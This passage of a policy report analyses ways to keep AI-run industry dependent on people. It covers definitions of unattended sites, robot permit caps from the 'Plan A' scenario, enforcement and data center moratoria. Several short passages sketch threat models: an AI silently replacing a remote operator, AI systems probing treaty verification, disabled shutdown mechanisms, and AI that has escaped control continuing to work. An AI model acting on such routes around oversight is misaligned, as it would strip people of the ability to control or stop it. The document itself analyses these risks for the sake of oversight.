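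The measure also needs a time limit. A well-stocked site may lose nothing on the day its people leave and everything three months later.

### Three sites compared

The table gives rough grades to three imaginary sites, using the data center levels for repair. At a conventional car plant, robots weld and paint while people do the final assembly and fix the robots. An electronics line runs in the dark, as some in China already do, but trucks bring its components and an outside firm sends a crew when a machine breaks. In a data center, robots replace servers and network parts, and people look after the power and cooling. The last two rows of the table assume that outside crews and suppliers leave along with the staff.

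| Definition | Car plant | Electronics line | Data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work | Partly automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Repair | Level 0 | Level 0 | Level 3 for servers, 0 for power and cooling |
| Physical capability of the machines | Low: strong arms, bolted down | Low: fixed and specialized | High: mobile and dexterous |
| Unattended running time | Minutes | Days | Weeks |
| Output lost on the first day | All | Little or none | Little or none |
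| Output lost after a year | All | All | All or nearly all |

The definitions differ most on the electronics line. A rule against empty floors would close it, even though its repair crew can halt it just as the car workers can halt their plant. A rule on capability would not cover it, because its machines can't walk or handle unfamiliar objects. A rule on running time would cover both the line and the data center, but also most data centers without robots, since servers don't need anyone in the hall while they work. By Cotra's measure, applied over a full year, none of the three has reached adequacy, though the data center may be borderline.

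A factory's autonomy depends more on whether it can make its own repairs than on whether its floor is empty. Suppose a fault stops the electronics line once every ten days on average. If faults come at random, the chance that the line runs for T days without repair is e^(−T/10), which is about 5% for thirty days. If the owner installs robots that can fix 90% of faults, a fault that needs a person comes only once every 100 days on average, and the chance of running for thirty days without one rises to 74%. If the robots can fix 99%, the average rises to 1,000 days. The floor is empty in all three cases, but a strike by the repair crew would stop the line after about ten days on average without the robots, and after nearly three years with robots that fix 99% of faults.

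Resupply sets a separate limit on autonomy. If a production line keeps sixty days' worth of components, it stops sixty days after deliveries end, however good its robots are. People who deliver components would then have more leverage than people who fix machines, until the owner stored more components.

The robots themselves also break. Engineers planning data centers in orbit have to take this seriously, because no technician can walk in. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) proposes fixed arms that can repair mobile robots, mobile robots that can bring parts to the arms, at least one spare robot or an equivalent set of parts, and then a visiting servicing machine. People would step in only if all of that failed. If each of n robots works a fraction a of the time and any k of them are enough, the chance of having enough is

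A = Σ C(n, j) aʲ (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j robots from n. With four robots that each work 95% of the time, at least two are available 99.95% of the time, or all but about four hours a year. The paper treats this as optimistic, because a software bug or a power failure could disable all four at once. Even so, a handful of imperfect robots could keep one another going for a long time. What they couldn't do is make more robots, so the remaining leverage would lie with the people who build and launch them.

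A workable legal line might therefore combine Cotra's measure with a fixed period. The law could require a permit for any site that would keep more than half its output for ninety days without its staff, outside crews, remote operators or deliveries. An inspector could estimate this from repair logs and stock records, which show how often the site needed a person and how soon it would run short, and then check the estimate with a brief trial instead of a full ninety-day one. Both thresholds are as arbitrary as Cotra's 25%, but a company would find them harder to dispute than a level it had assigned itself. The main gap is that a hundred data centers could each fall below the threshold alone but exceed it together by sharing robots and spare parts.

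### Ways around a definition

The easiest way to comply with a rule about unstaffed buildings is to put someone in them. Uber tried something similar with cars in California in 2016. According to Fortune (2016), the state defined autonomous vehicles by their "capability" to drive without a person's active control or monitoring. Uber launched a service in San Francisco without a permit, with one employee in the driver's seat and an engineer beside them, and argued that cars needing a monitor fell outside the definition. The state rejected this argument and revoked the registration of 16 cars a week after the launch. Uber then moved its fleet to Arizona, which required no special permit. By March 2017 the company was preparing to apply for a California permit, according to Fortune's *Uber Wants a Permit to Restart Its Self-Driving Car Pilot in California* (2017).

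A token guard at a factory would not affect Cotra's measure, since output would be the same without him. But a company could fake dependence on people by programming a production line to stop unless someone presses a button every hour. That person could stop the line by not pressing the button, but only until someone changed the program. A sound test would count only human work that the machines on site physically cannot do.

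Remotely operated machines are harder to classify. In SAE's 2018 edition, a car that sometimes relies on a remote person to take over after a failure is at Level 3. The Texas permit covers only Levels 4 and 5, so a company with such a system could argue that it doesn't need one. Hong and colleagues likewise put remotely controlled repair at Level 2. A lower grade makes sense for safety, because a person is making the decisions, but it's a mistake for leverage. An AI could take the remote operator's place through the same connection, and an inspector on site would see no change. A leverage law should therefore treat a remotely controlled robot as autonomous.

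A company could also get around capability thresholds by splitting one robot into several. A cart without arms can carry parts to an arm without wheels, and neither would count as a general-purpose robot. This could happen without any intent to evade the law. Microsoft's team chose small cooperating units because of cost, and the orbital design divides labor the same way. Regulators would have to grade all the machines at a site together, which requires knowing what is there. A new platform in Beijing might help. It gives each humanoid an identity that follows it from manufacture through maintenance to scrapping, with "ID cards" to come, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026). But the platform registers only humanoids, so it would miss the cart and the arm.

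Software updates can make almost any grade given at the point of sale out of date. If Cotra is right that today's humanoids are limited more by their AI than by their bodies, an update could push a legal fleet over the limit overnight. Texas gives permit holders thirty days to report a material change, which is a long time when robots can change that quickly. Perlo and colleagues say current robot rules are ill-suited to systems that keep learning after they go into use. A stricter law could grade each robot by what its body could do with the best software available anywhere. That would close the loophole, but it would also restrict many machines that now do very little, and their grades would keep rising as AI improved, even if their owners never changed them.

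## Capping robots with tradable permits, and policing the cap

Once a law defines which robots it covers, it can limit how many of them there are. A robot cap-and-trade sets a legal ceiling on the number of robots and divides it into permits that companies can buy at auction and resell. The most detailed version is in Plan A, the proposed deal between the United States, China and other countries whose limit of fourfold growth a year would buy anywhere from no time to a few years. Plan A comes from the nonprofit AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that the group released in July 2026. Its authors present the deal as a recommendation, and only the effects of the deal as predictions. Five of the six estimated the chance that something like it will happen, and their answers ranged from 3% to 15%, as Hamamoto (2026) reports in *What Is AI 2040?*

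### The cap in the scenario

In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI down, and most other countries join them. Robot production takes off in 2032. The member countries restrict AI-run industry to special economic zones, which they monitor much as they monitor data centers, and let robot and chip production grow no more than fourfold a year. The American ceiling for 2032 is 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100s, a 2022 Nvidia chip used as a unit of computing power. Companies want far more, so permits become the expensive part of owning a robot, at around $200,000 each. According to Hamamoto, the deal gives the United States 35% of the world's robots and chips, a share that implies a world ceiling of roughly 230 million robots.

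Accounts of the plan differ on how much growth it would allow. In their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, Rodriguez and Cox describe nations capping growth at one doubling a year, half as many doublings as a fourfold limit allows. They may have meant growth in the economy or computing power, not robot production. A treaty would have to be clear about this, because a twofold cap on robots would cause several times as much delay as a fourfold one.

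The plan would still allow enormous growth. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. In the scenario, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032 alone, and world output rises about 200-fold over the 2030s. According to a footnote, world output would rise further without "severe limits" on AI progress and robot production.

### Reasons for limiting robots

The cap is partly meant to keep a country that breaks the deal from quickly rebuilding its chip factories. With fewer robots, the country would take longer to replace the computing power it is supposed to lose.

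But a large fab needs something like 10,000 construction workers at the busiest stage, so one percent of the American quota of 80 million robots could staff 80 such sites, even if each robot did only one person's work. By then the shortage would be of ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, not labor. The cap could slow rebuilding while a country had a few hundred thousand robots, but at the scenario's 2032 level it would hardly matter unless it also kept robots out of the factories that make chip equipment.

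Plan A also provides for destroying robots if the deal breaks down, either by bombing them or by having them destroy themselves. One reviewer wondered whether this makes the cap redundant. It would if the destruction worked, but the cap is a useful backup because it leaves fewer robots to destroy. Tom Davidson of Forethought, writing about the same idea for chips, warned that a country planning to defect could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism beforehand, and that a delay of a few days in destroying its computing power could be fatal.

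The cap is also meant to soften the economic shock. Even with it, the share of American work done by AI systems and robots, weighted by value, rises from about 20% in 2032 to about 85% in 2035. The reviewer pointed out that the two purposes call for different start dates. Rebuilt fabs are a small worry when the deal begins and a larger one later, so negotiators could leave robots out of the main agreement and add them after a year or two. But the reviewer's median forecast for a large shock to jobs is 2031, in which case a cap starting in 2032 would be too late to cushion it.

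The plan aims to keep AI dependent on people only temporarily, and the cap slows the loss of human leverage in the meantime. By 2040 in the scenario, people have deliberately handed over so many institutions and so much equipment to AI systems that they couldn't shut all the systems down even if they wanted to. They do this after a decade of research has convinced them that the systems are trustworthy.

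### What a permit would be worth

Suppose a robot costs $30,000 and replaces labor at $30 an hour. Ignoring power and repairs, it pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. A $200,000 permit raises the total cost to $230,000, which takes about 7,700 hours to recover. That is under eleven months of continuous work, or nearly four years on a single shift totaling 2,000 hours a year.

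An investment that pays back in less than a year is a bargain, and buyers competing for a fixed number of permits would bid the price up until it stopped being one. This supports the reviewer, who thought $200,000 looked too low given the plan's other assumptions. To check, let w be the value of an hour's work, H the hours a robot works in a year, m its yearly running cost and K its purchase price. If the permit lasts as long as the robot, the most a buyer would pay for it is

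P = a(wH − m) − K,

where a converts a yearly income into a lump sum today. For an income that lasts L years and an investor who wants a yearly return of r, a = (1 − (1 + r)^−L)/r.

If a robot works 7,000 hours a year, costs $20,000 to power and repair, and lasts three years, and the investor wants a 20% return, then a is about 2.1 and the permit is worth $370,000. The permit's value depends heavily on how long it lasts. The table spreads the robot's price over its three-year life and also shows how much an hour of work must be worth to justify a $200,000 permit.

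| Life of the permit | Worth of a permit if work is worth $30 an hour | Value of an hour's work that justifies $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $146,000 | $39 |
| 3 years | $370,000 | $18 |
| Forever | $879,000 | $11 |

So the reviewer is right if permits last several years and robots keep earning $30 an hour. If a robot worked at twice human pace, as Forethought assumed in its estimate, a three-year permit would be worth more than $800,000.

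Robots probably wouldn't keep earning $30 an hour, though. Eighty million robots working 7,000 hours a year each would supply 560 billion hours, about twice what all American workers supply today. The first million would take the most valuable jobs, such as building other robots, and later ones would do less valuable work. In a market with a single price, the least valuable job that still gets a robot sets the permit price. Investors in an economy growing by 50% a year would also demand much more than a 20% return. At a 50% return, the price of the three-year permit falls from $370,000 to $237,000, even if robots still earn $30 an hour. And a buyer who knows that the cap may be four times higher next year won't pay much for a permit that lasts forever. A price of $200,000 looks too low for the first million robots and about right for the eightieth million.

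It's more doubtful that the cap would bind at all. To make 80 million humanoids in 2032, manufacturers would have to multiply their 2025 output of about 16,000 by 3.4 every year, and that is only the American quota. Other kinds of robot would count toward the quota too, but Denain and Rivière thought that even 15 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would take unusual luck. In *The Robotics Bottleneck*, James Pethokoukis (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, sees plausible reason to think that humanoids are still in the very early days of deployment. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) are very optimistic about what AI will be able to do, but consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. If they are right, there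 will be more permits than robots, and a permit will be worth roughly nothing.

### Fewer but better robots

A flat permit price per robot favors more capable robots. Without permits, a $30,000 robot is a better deal than a $100,000 one that does twice as much work, because the expensive robot costs $50,000 for the same amount of work as the cheap one. If each robot needs a $200,000 permit, that amount of work costs $230,000 with the cheap robot and $150,000 with the expensive one. Japanese manufacturers made a similar shift after Japan limited its car exports to the United States in 1981, when they began sending bigger and better-equipped cars. A cap on the number of robots would encourage manufacturers to develop the most capable robots they could, which are the ones most likely to replace the people AI still needs.

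Trading adds to the problem because a permit market is meant to move permits to whoever can make the most money with them. In an economy short of chips and robots, that would often be the owner of a fab, a power plant or a robot factory. Automating these places reduces people's leverage the most. A robot that stacks shelves and a robot that services lithography machines each use one permit, though the second matters far more.

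Regulators could deal with this by issuing separate classes of permit. They might sell plenty for shops, farms and care homes, and few or none for chip production, power and the making of robots. Companies would then have an incentive to buy a shop permit and use it in a chip fab, so inspectors would have to check where robots worked as well as how many there were. The market would also lose some of its efficiency, the usual reason for having one, but that loss is acceptable in a safety policy meant to slow the automation of fabs.

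### The citizens' dividend

Under Plan A, the American government would pay most of the fees from robot and computing permits to all American adults. Each adult's share would be $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035, in 2025 dollars, according to Hamamoto. People outside the United States would get much less, an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035, which Plan A calls "a concession to political reality".

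The first dividend of $45,000 per adult is roughly consistent with a permit price of $200,000. Paying it to the roughly 270 million adults in the United States would take $12 trillion. If the number of robots had quadrupled to 80 million, selling permits for the 60 million new ones would raise the same amount, and fees for computing power would add to it. By 2035 a fourfold cap would allow 64 times as many robots, but the dividend would be only 22 times as large, which is consistent with the fee per robot falling by about two-thirds as robots become less scarce. The plan describes these numbers as uncertain, and most of the money depends on growth that Moll and Imas consider extremely unlikely.

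A dividend would give voters a reason to support a cap that raises the price of goods, but it would also give them a reason to want more permits sold. A larger cap would mean larger checks as long as each extra permit brought in more money than was lost by selling the others at a lower price. The reviewer expected Democrats to demand strict caps to protect jobs and Republicans to demand high ones to create wealth. Once the checks became most people's main income, voters in both parties might want high caps.

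The dividend might not last either. An Epoch AI article sets out the argument that a basic income is fragile because it depends on the state continuing to support citizens whose labor has become nearly worthless. Workers won much of their political power when they could strike. The article discusses giving people capital of their own, along with kill switches for the machines, so that they would still have something to withhold. Permits could serve the same purpose if the law made each one lapse every year unless its owner, an ordinary citizen, agreed to renew it. Citizens would then be leasing out robots' right to work instead of relying on a government payment. That would restore some leverage over companies that obey the law, but an AI system that had escaped human control would have no reason to stop working when its permits lapsed.

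### Counting the robots

The plan's checks on chips show roughly what a robot count would involve. Large owners of AI chips and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, and analysts from many countries look for discrepancies. In the scenario, the analysts at first cannot trace about 1% of sales. They then trace half of that using satellite images of data centers, and the governments offer money and amnesty to anyone who reports the rest.

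The same error rate would matter more for robots in some ways. One percent of the American cap is 800,000 robots. Satellites can find a data center by its cooling equipment and power lines, but a factory or warehouse that uses robots looks like any other from above. But a few thousand hidden robots are less dangerous than a few thousand hidden copies of a powerful AI model, because robots can't be duplicated overnight and they need parts and charging.

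Confining AI-run industry to special zones would make robots much easier to count. Inspectors could check them at the gates and treat any robot found doing industrial work outside a zone as illegal without looking up its permit. People outside could also cut off a zone's electricity or deliveries, provided the zone did not contain its own power plants, mines and fabs. To preserve that leverage, a government could spread the chip supply chain over several zones and leave people in charge of the transport between them. The drawback is that robots would be hard to use in hospitals, homes and farms, where aging countries most want them.

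Registration would have to start at the factory. Each robot could get an identity number tied to a permit when it is made, and keep that number until an inspector sees the robot scrapped. Beijing already has a platform that tracks humanoid robots from manufacture to scrapping, which is a start, though it exists to help the industry rather than limit it. Selling permits when robots are made would also keep companies from stockpiling robots before they could legally use them.

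Inspectors wouldn't need to check every robot. If a fraction f of the robots at a site are unregistered and an inspector picks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of the robots at a site are unregistered, inspectors who check 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The same 300 checks are enough even at a site with a million robots. But inspectors can only check sites they know about, and a careful cheat would keep the unregistered robots somewhere else.

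The fine has to be large because the permit is expensive. If an owner who skips a $200,000 permit has a 10% chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $2 million per robot for the owner to lose money on average. Few small companies could pay that, so a regulator would probably also need the power to confiscate robots and prosecute managers.

People would object to the inspections. The writer Ramez Naam argued that Plan A's restrictions violate at least the spirit of the First Amendment and of the Fourth, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, replied that it is hyperbolic to equate limits on computing with the worst governments of the twentieth century, but accepted that the restrictions have real downsides, especially if superintelligence never arrives. American courts already let inspectors enter gun shops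 and mines without a warrant, because those trades have long been closely regulated. The same exception could plausibly cover robot factories and industrial zones, but not private homes, even though a home robot that can cook and clean has many of the skills of a factory worker.

### Converted machines and hidden factories

A cap on new robots doesn't cover existing machines that become robots later. Factories already use more than four million robot arms, and better software could let many of them do work they can't do now. Kits can turn an ordinary excavator into a self-driving one. A narrow definition of "robot" would also miss a cart and an arm that are separate machines but work together.

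Chips in home computers and game consoles pose a similar problem for Plan A. They are too weak and scattered to matter today, but might matter collectively if production grew. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that if output seemed on track to reach about twice its current level, governments could ration ordinary consumer chips through cap-and-trade, redesign them so that nobody could train AI on them, or do both by capping only the chips that hadn't been redesigned. Robots could be regulated the same way. A machine too weak, too slow or too firmly bolted down to do restricted work would need no permit, while one that could do such work after a software update would need one. But it's probably harder to make a robot that can fold laundry and can't plug in a cable than to make a graphics chip that is useless for training.

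In his criticism of Plan A, Davidson also raises the possibility that a country that wanted to cheat could have millions of expert-level AI systems search for weaknesses in the verification system. He proposes that AI models everywhere have guardrails against helping with this. An intruder who could edit the robot registry could give illegal robots valid numbers, so inspectors would need physical evidence as well, and the robots' parts may be the most useful kind.

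### Gears, screws and magnets

A covert robot factory still has to get components, and precision reducers are the obvious ones to watch, because by Denain and Rivière's count the world makes only enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Their gears fit together with almost no looseness, which keeps a robot's hand from wobbling at the end of its arm. Each humanoid needs many reducers, so a regulator who knew where they all went could estimate how many robots had been made, and notice if a company bought ten times as many as its declared output required.

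The shortage won't limit robots for long, though. If demand surged at the end of 2027, the growth that Denain and Rivière consider plausible would need ten to twenty times today's supply of reducers by the end of 2030, unless designers found ways to use fewer. The scenario's 60 million new American robots in 2032 would need about 120 times today's supply if all of them were humanoids. In a slower market the shortage would last longer, but only because fewer people wanted robots. The shortage reflects past demand, and companies will invest to end it once they expect enough orders.

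Control over reducers is also much looser than control over chip equipment. Two Japanese companies, Harmonic Drive Systems and Nabtesco, long dominated the market for the most precise types, but Chinese manufacturers such as Leaderdrive are now serious competitors at lower prices. No company has a monopoly comparable to ASML's, and a government could build its own supply with good grinding machines and a few years of practice. Designers can also avoid the most precise gears by using planetary gears, in which small wheels circle a central one. These are simpler and slightly less accurate, and many four-legged robots and some cheaper humanoids already use them.

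Other parts are scarce too. Some humanoids move their legs with planetary roller screws, threaded rods that turn a motor's spin into a straight push, and few companies can grind the threads accurately enough. Most compact motors need rare-earth magnets, and China produces around 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025 China began to require export licenses for several rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Within weeks, Elon Musk told investors that this was holding up Tesla's Optimus humanoid. Restricting one component can therefore disrupt a robot program, but China is unlikely to use magnets to limit its own robots.

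Components are therefore better for counting robots than for rationing them. A rule could require manufacturers of reducers, roller screws and large motors to report every sale, much as chemical companies report sales of ingredients for explosives. Regulators could also require a permit for each powered joint instead of each robot. Splitting a robot into a cart and an arm would then no longer reduce the number of permits required, and a dexterous hand would need more permits than a simple gripper. Manufacturers would respond by designing robots with fewer joints. Those robots would usually be less capable, which serves the policy's safety aim.

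### Comparison with Europe's carbon market

The European Union's emissions trading system has been running since 2005. It covers about 10,000 power stations and factories, along with airlines and large ships. Each year their operators must hand over one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the total number of allowances falls over time. Emissions from the power stations and factories have dropped by about half since the system began, though part of that drop is due to subsidies for wind and solar power.

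Monitoring works well, mostly because inspectors rarely have to measure emissions at the chimney. Operators calculate their emissions from the fuel they burned, and independent auditors check the figures against invoices and meters. A coal plant has to buy its coal, so it can't easily hide how much it burns. An operator with too few allowances pays a fine of €100 a tonne, adjusted for inflation, and still has to hand over the missing allowances. This modest fine is enough because cheating is hard to hide. Counting reducers would apply the same method to robots. The match is imperfect because coal burns once, while a robot can work for years, be passed to new owners, and supply spare joints for an unregistered robot after it breaks.

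The carbon market's weaknesses were oversupply and theft. In the first three years, governments issued more allowances than companies needed, and by the end of 2007 the price was close to zero. Plan A's cap could also exceed demand if robot production grows more slowly than Plan A assumes, and a cap that rises fourfold a year would be harder to correct than one that shrinks a little. In January 2011, thieves broke into several national registries and stole allowances worth about €30 million, which forced the European Commission to suspend part of the market. An attacker with capable AI would be more formidable than these thieves, who were ordinary criminals after money.

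The carbon market also risks leakage, which is when companies avoid a cap by moving production to places it doesn't cover. The European Union gave free allowances to the industries most likely to leave, such as steel and cement. In 2026 it began charging importers for the carbon emitted in making certain goods. Economists have found little sign that factories moved away because of the system, though the free allowances may be the reason.

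Neither free permits nor import charges suit robots very well. Free permits would protect robot-heavy industries at home, but would also cut the revenue for the dividend. An import charge would require customs officers to work out how many hours robots had spent on a foreign washing machine, with no meter or fuel bill to consult. Leakage would also do more harm than it does with carbon, because a robot factory that moves abroad can build more robot factories there, whereas a relocated cement works emits roughly as much carbon dioxide as before. An import charge would have no effect on robots that never make anything for export.

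## Halting or restricting new data centers and chip factories

Data centers and fabs are easier to count than robots because there are fewer of them and companies can't secretly move them across borders. A government could limit how many facilities companies build, or it could leave the number unrestricted but ban sites that run without people.

Limiting the number of data centers and chip factories slows AI down, because models need computing power to train and run, but it does little to keep AI dependent on people. Halving the number of data centers roughly halves AI's output both with and without people, so θ, Mohseni's term for the fraction of its output that AI could produce alone, stays the same. People gain only because any damage they could do would be a larger fraction of a smaller total. Limiting autonomy keeps θ down and lets AI grow as fast as builders can work. People would have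 less leverage over ten data centers maintained by robots than over a hundred that fail without human technicians.

Almost all the political activity so far concerns quantity.

### The federal bill

The most sweeping proposal is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill that Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced in the U.S. Senate on March 25, 2026. It would stop all building and upgrading of AI data centers on the day it became law. The bill covers any site whose owner uses it to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks that can take at least 20 kilowatts each.

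The halt would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions. Federal officials would have to approve AI products before release. Workers would have to share in the gains from AI and robotics, and policies would have to prevent job losses. New data centers would not be allowed to raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or take subsidies, and they would have to create union jobs. Nearby communities could reject them. Some of these conditions are almost impossible to meet in full, but Congress would decide when it had met them, so they are more a statement of aims than a legal test.

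Safety is the first of the bill's stated reasons. Its findings cite AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe people out, and Elon Musk's remark that he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors, also spoke of existential harm, but put surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electric bills ahead of it (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

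The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee. *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS, called it unlikely to advance in either chamber. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill would affect human leverage mostly by accident. The Energy Department would have to report every quarter how many jobs each AI data center had created, which would supply a small part of the count that Cotra wants. But because the bill defines a data center as buildings, equipment and other "stationary items", a company could probably bring in mobile repair robots without breaking the ban on upgrades.

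### State and local pauses

Maine's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium on new data centers on April 14, covering sites above 20 MW, and Governor Janet Mills vetoed it ten days later, according to Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria*. New York's legislature was next, approving a one-year halt in June, as French (2026) reported in *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it that summer, but in July she ordered a narrower pause of up to a year on state environmental permits for data centers of 50 MW or more. Her order exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research, and it does not affect local permits, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*.

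Hochul said she was concerned about household bills, the power grid, land, noise and water. At the time, New York had four data centers of this size and applications for 39 more (Inside Climate News, *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*). By December 2, a stricter state bill was on its way to her for signature (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*).

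On August 3, Texas Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to stop connecting new data centers to the grid until they had audited the projects, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas halts power grid connections for new data centers* (2026). ERCOT, the grid operator, aimed to finish the audit by December, according to Walton's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (2026). Abbott had also ordered a pause on environmental permits, which ended in November, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026).

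A halt in Virginia would matter far more than the one in New York. Inside Climate News reported that Virginia had 11,275 MW of data centers running at the end of 2025, compared with 657 MW in New York and New Jersey combined. Virginia lawmakers proposed moratoria in October, according to the Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers* (2026). Loudoun County, which has the world's densest cluster of data centers, had already voted to pause new applications.

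By October, nearly 500 American towns, cities and counties had paused or banned data centers, according to Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). Charlotte, North Carolina, chose a 150-day pause that exempts existing projects, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). In Monterey Park, California, 88% of voters backed a permanent ban, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026).

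Local moratoria have barely slowed data center construction. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed the affected projects individually and found that only three were likely to be delayed, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Those three total 2.3 gigawatts (GW), out of 21 GW planned in areas with moratoria. The others avoided delay because the pauses applied to different sites, permits or dates. Companies expect to open 38 GW in 2027, so the delayed projects equal about three weeks of construction at that pace. The count excludes the Texas permit pause and is weak evidence of what a national halt would do.

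The local movement shows that politicians can oppose data centers and survive politically. Bernard (2026) found in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* that the share of state and federal data center bills offering new or bigger incentives fell from about 32% to 11% in a year. But a safety policy can't rely on this opposition for long. A developer can answer most of the neighbors' complaints by building a private power plant, recycling the cooling water and muffling the fans, none of which makes the AI inside safer.

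### Where the chips go instead

The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* warns that developers who face a ban may choose an adjacent state with weaker rules. This also happens between countries. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and resumed in 2022. Developers built across the strait in Johor, Malaysia, which grew from almost no data centers into one of Southeast Asia's largest markets.

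A federal halt would end the competition between states. Sanders's bill also tries to stop sites from moving abroad by forbidding exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers in any country without comparable laws. Few countries have such laws, so at first the ban would cover most of the world. Taiwan makes most of the best chips, but American export law already covers many foreign-made chips that depend on American designs or tools. The ban could not stop China from installing chips of its own.

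The effect of a halt on total computing power depends on what is scarce. If chips are scarce, closing a site in Virginia frees its chips for a site in Malaysia, and total computing power stays the same. If buildings and electricity are scarce, a halt leaves companies with chips they cannot install. Some companies were close to that point before any state acted. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in. Unused chips are an overhang that companies could install within months of a halt ending.

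A longer halt would do more lasting damage to chip supply because chipmakers would lose orders and cancel new fabs. Fabs take years to build, so the shortage would continue after the halt ended. This is the strongest safety argument for limiting data centers, but it holds only if buyers elsewhere don't place those orders instead.

### The draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit whose leaders think that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental work, would kill everyone if companies built it with current methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, four MIRI researchers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building it, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the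 treaty, and each could veto decisions.

The draft limits training by counting arithmetic operations. A training run of C operations on n chips, each capable of s operations a second and busy for a fraction u of the time, takes

t = C / (n·s·u).

Scher and colleagues apply this to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, running at half their top speed.

| Operations in a training run | Rule for new models | Time on 16 H100s |
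|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve | 7.3 days to 2 years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | More than 2 years |

The ban would start at less computation than companies had already used to train released models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using such models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

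The 16-chip figure also determines which hardware inspectors would watch. Within 120 days, every country in the agreement would have to gather all clusters above that size into declared sites, and update its register of them at least every 90 days. Owners would have to give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and could destroy them only under supervision. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

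The agreement also covers chip factories (fabs). Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the fab, through packaging and assembly, to the rack. Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Sales of chips between members would normally go through, but both leading powers would have to approve any sale of chipmaking equipment, because a fab can supply chips for much longer than the few years a chip lasts. The council could also cap yearly production at the amount needed to replace worn-out chips and allow modest growth. Plan A, by contrast, would let computing power grow fourfold a year.

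A limit on the number of operations used in training works only if training methods don't become more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a legal training run of 10²⁴ operations would match one of 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. They therefore propose also banning research into better training methods, a step they say would normally be a bad idea but is necessary here.

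One objection they discuss is that the draft leaves existing chips in place. A country that withdrew could try to build superintelligence quickly, whereas it might need a decade or more if everyone had dismantled their chips and fabs. They keep the chips so that people can go on using current AI, and rely on inspectors and the threat of enforcement to manage the risk. This places a heavy burden on a kind of enforcement that nobody has tried.

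The rules on training, chips and production put inspectors on site but don't require anyone else to work there. The draft also allows exceptions for specialized AI such as self-driving cars, and a repair robot could plausibly qualify. Gathering chips into a few known places makes them easier to seize or switch off. In Mohseni's terms, this raises γ, the damage people could do, but has no direct effect on θ.

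### Limiting research instead of buildings

A halt on construction is an imprecise way to slow dangerous research. AI companies use their chips both to serve customers and to develop new models, and a halt restricts both, although the fear that AI will rapidly improve AI concerns only development. A halt might not even slow the research. If a company uses 60% of its chips for research when the halt begins, it could stop serving customers and increase its research computing by two-thirds without any new buildings.

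The alternative is a cap on how much computing power each company may use for research. A rising tax would apply below the cap, and a limit on any one training run would serve as a backstop. Regulators could tighten these limits when models became dangerous and relax them later. If the worry were unemployment, they could tax the use of highly capable AI and leave research alone. Nicol Turner Lee and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, also want the companies themselves held accountable. They argue in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* that slowing construction won't stop the demand for computing.

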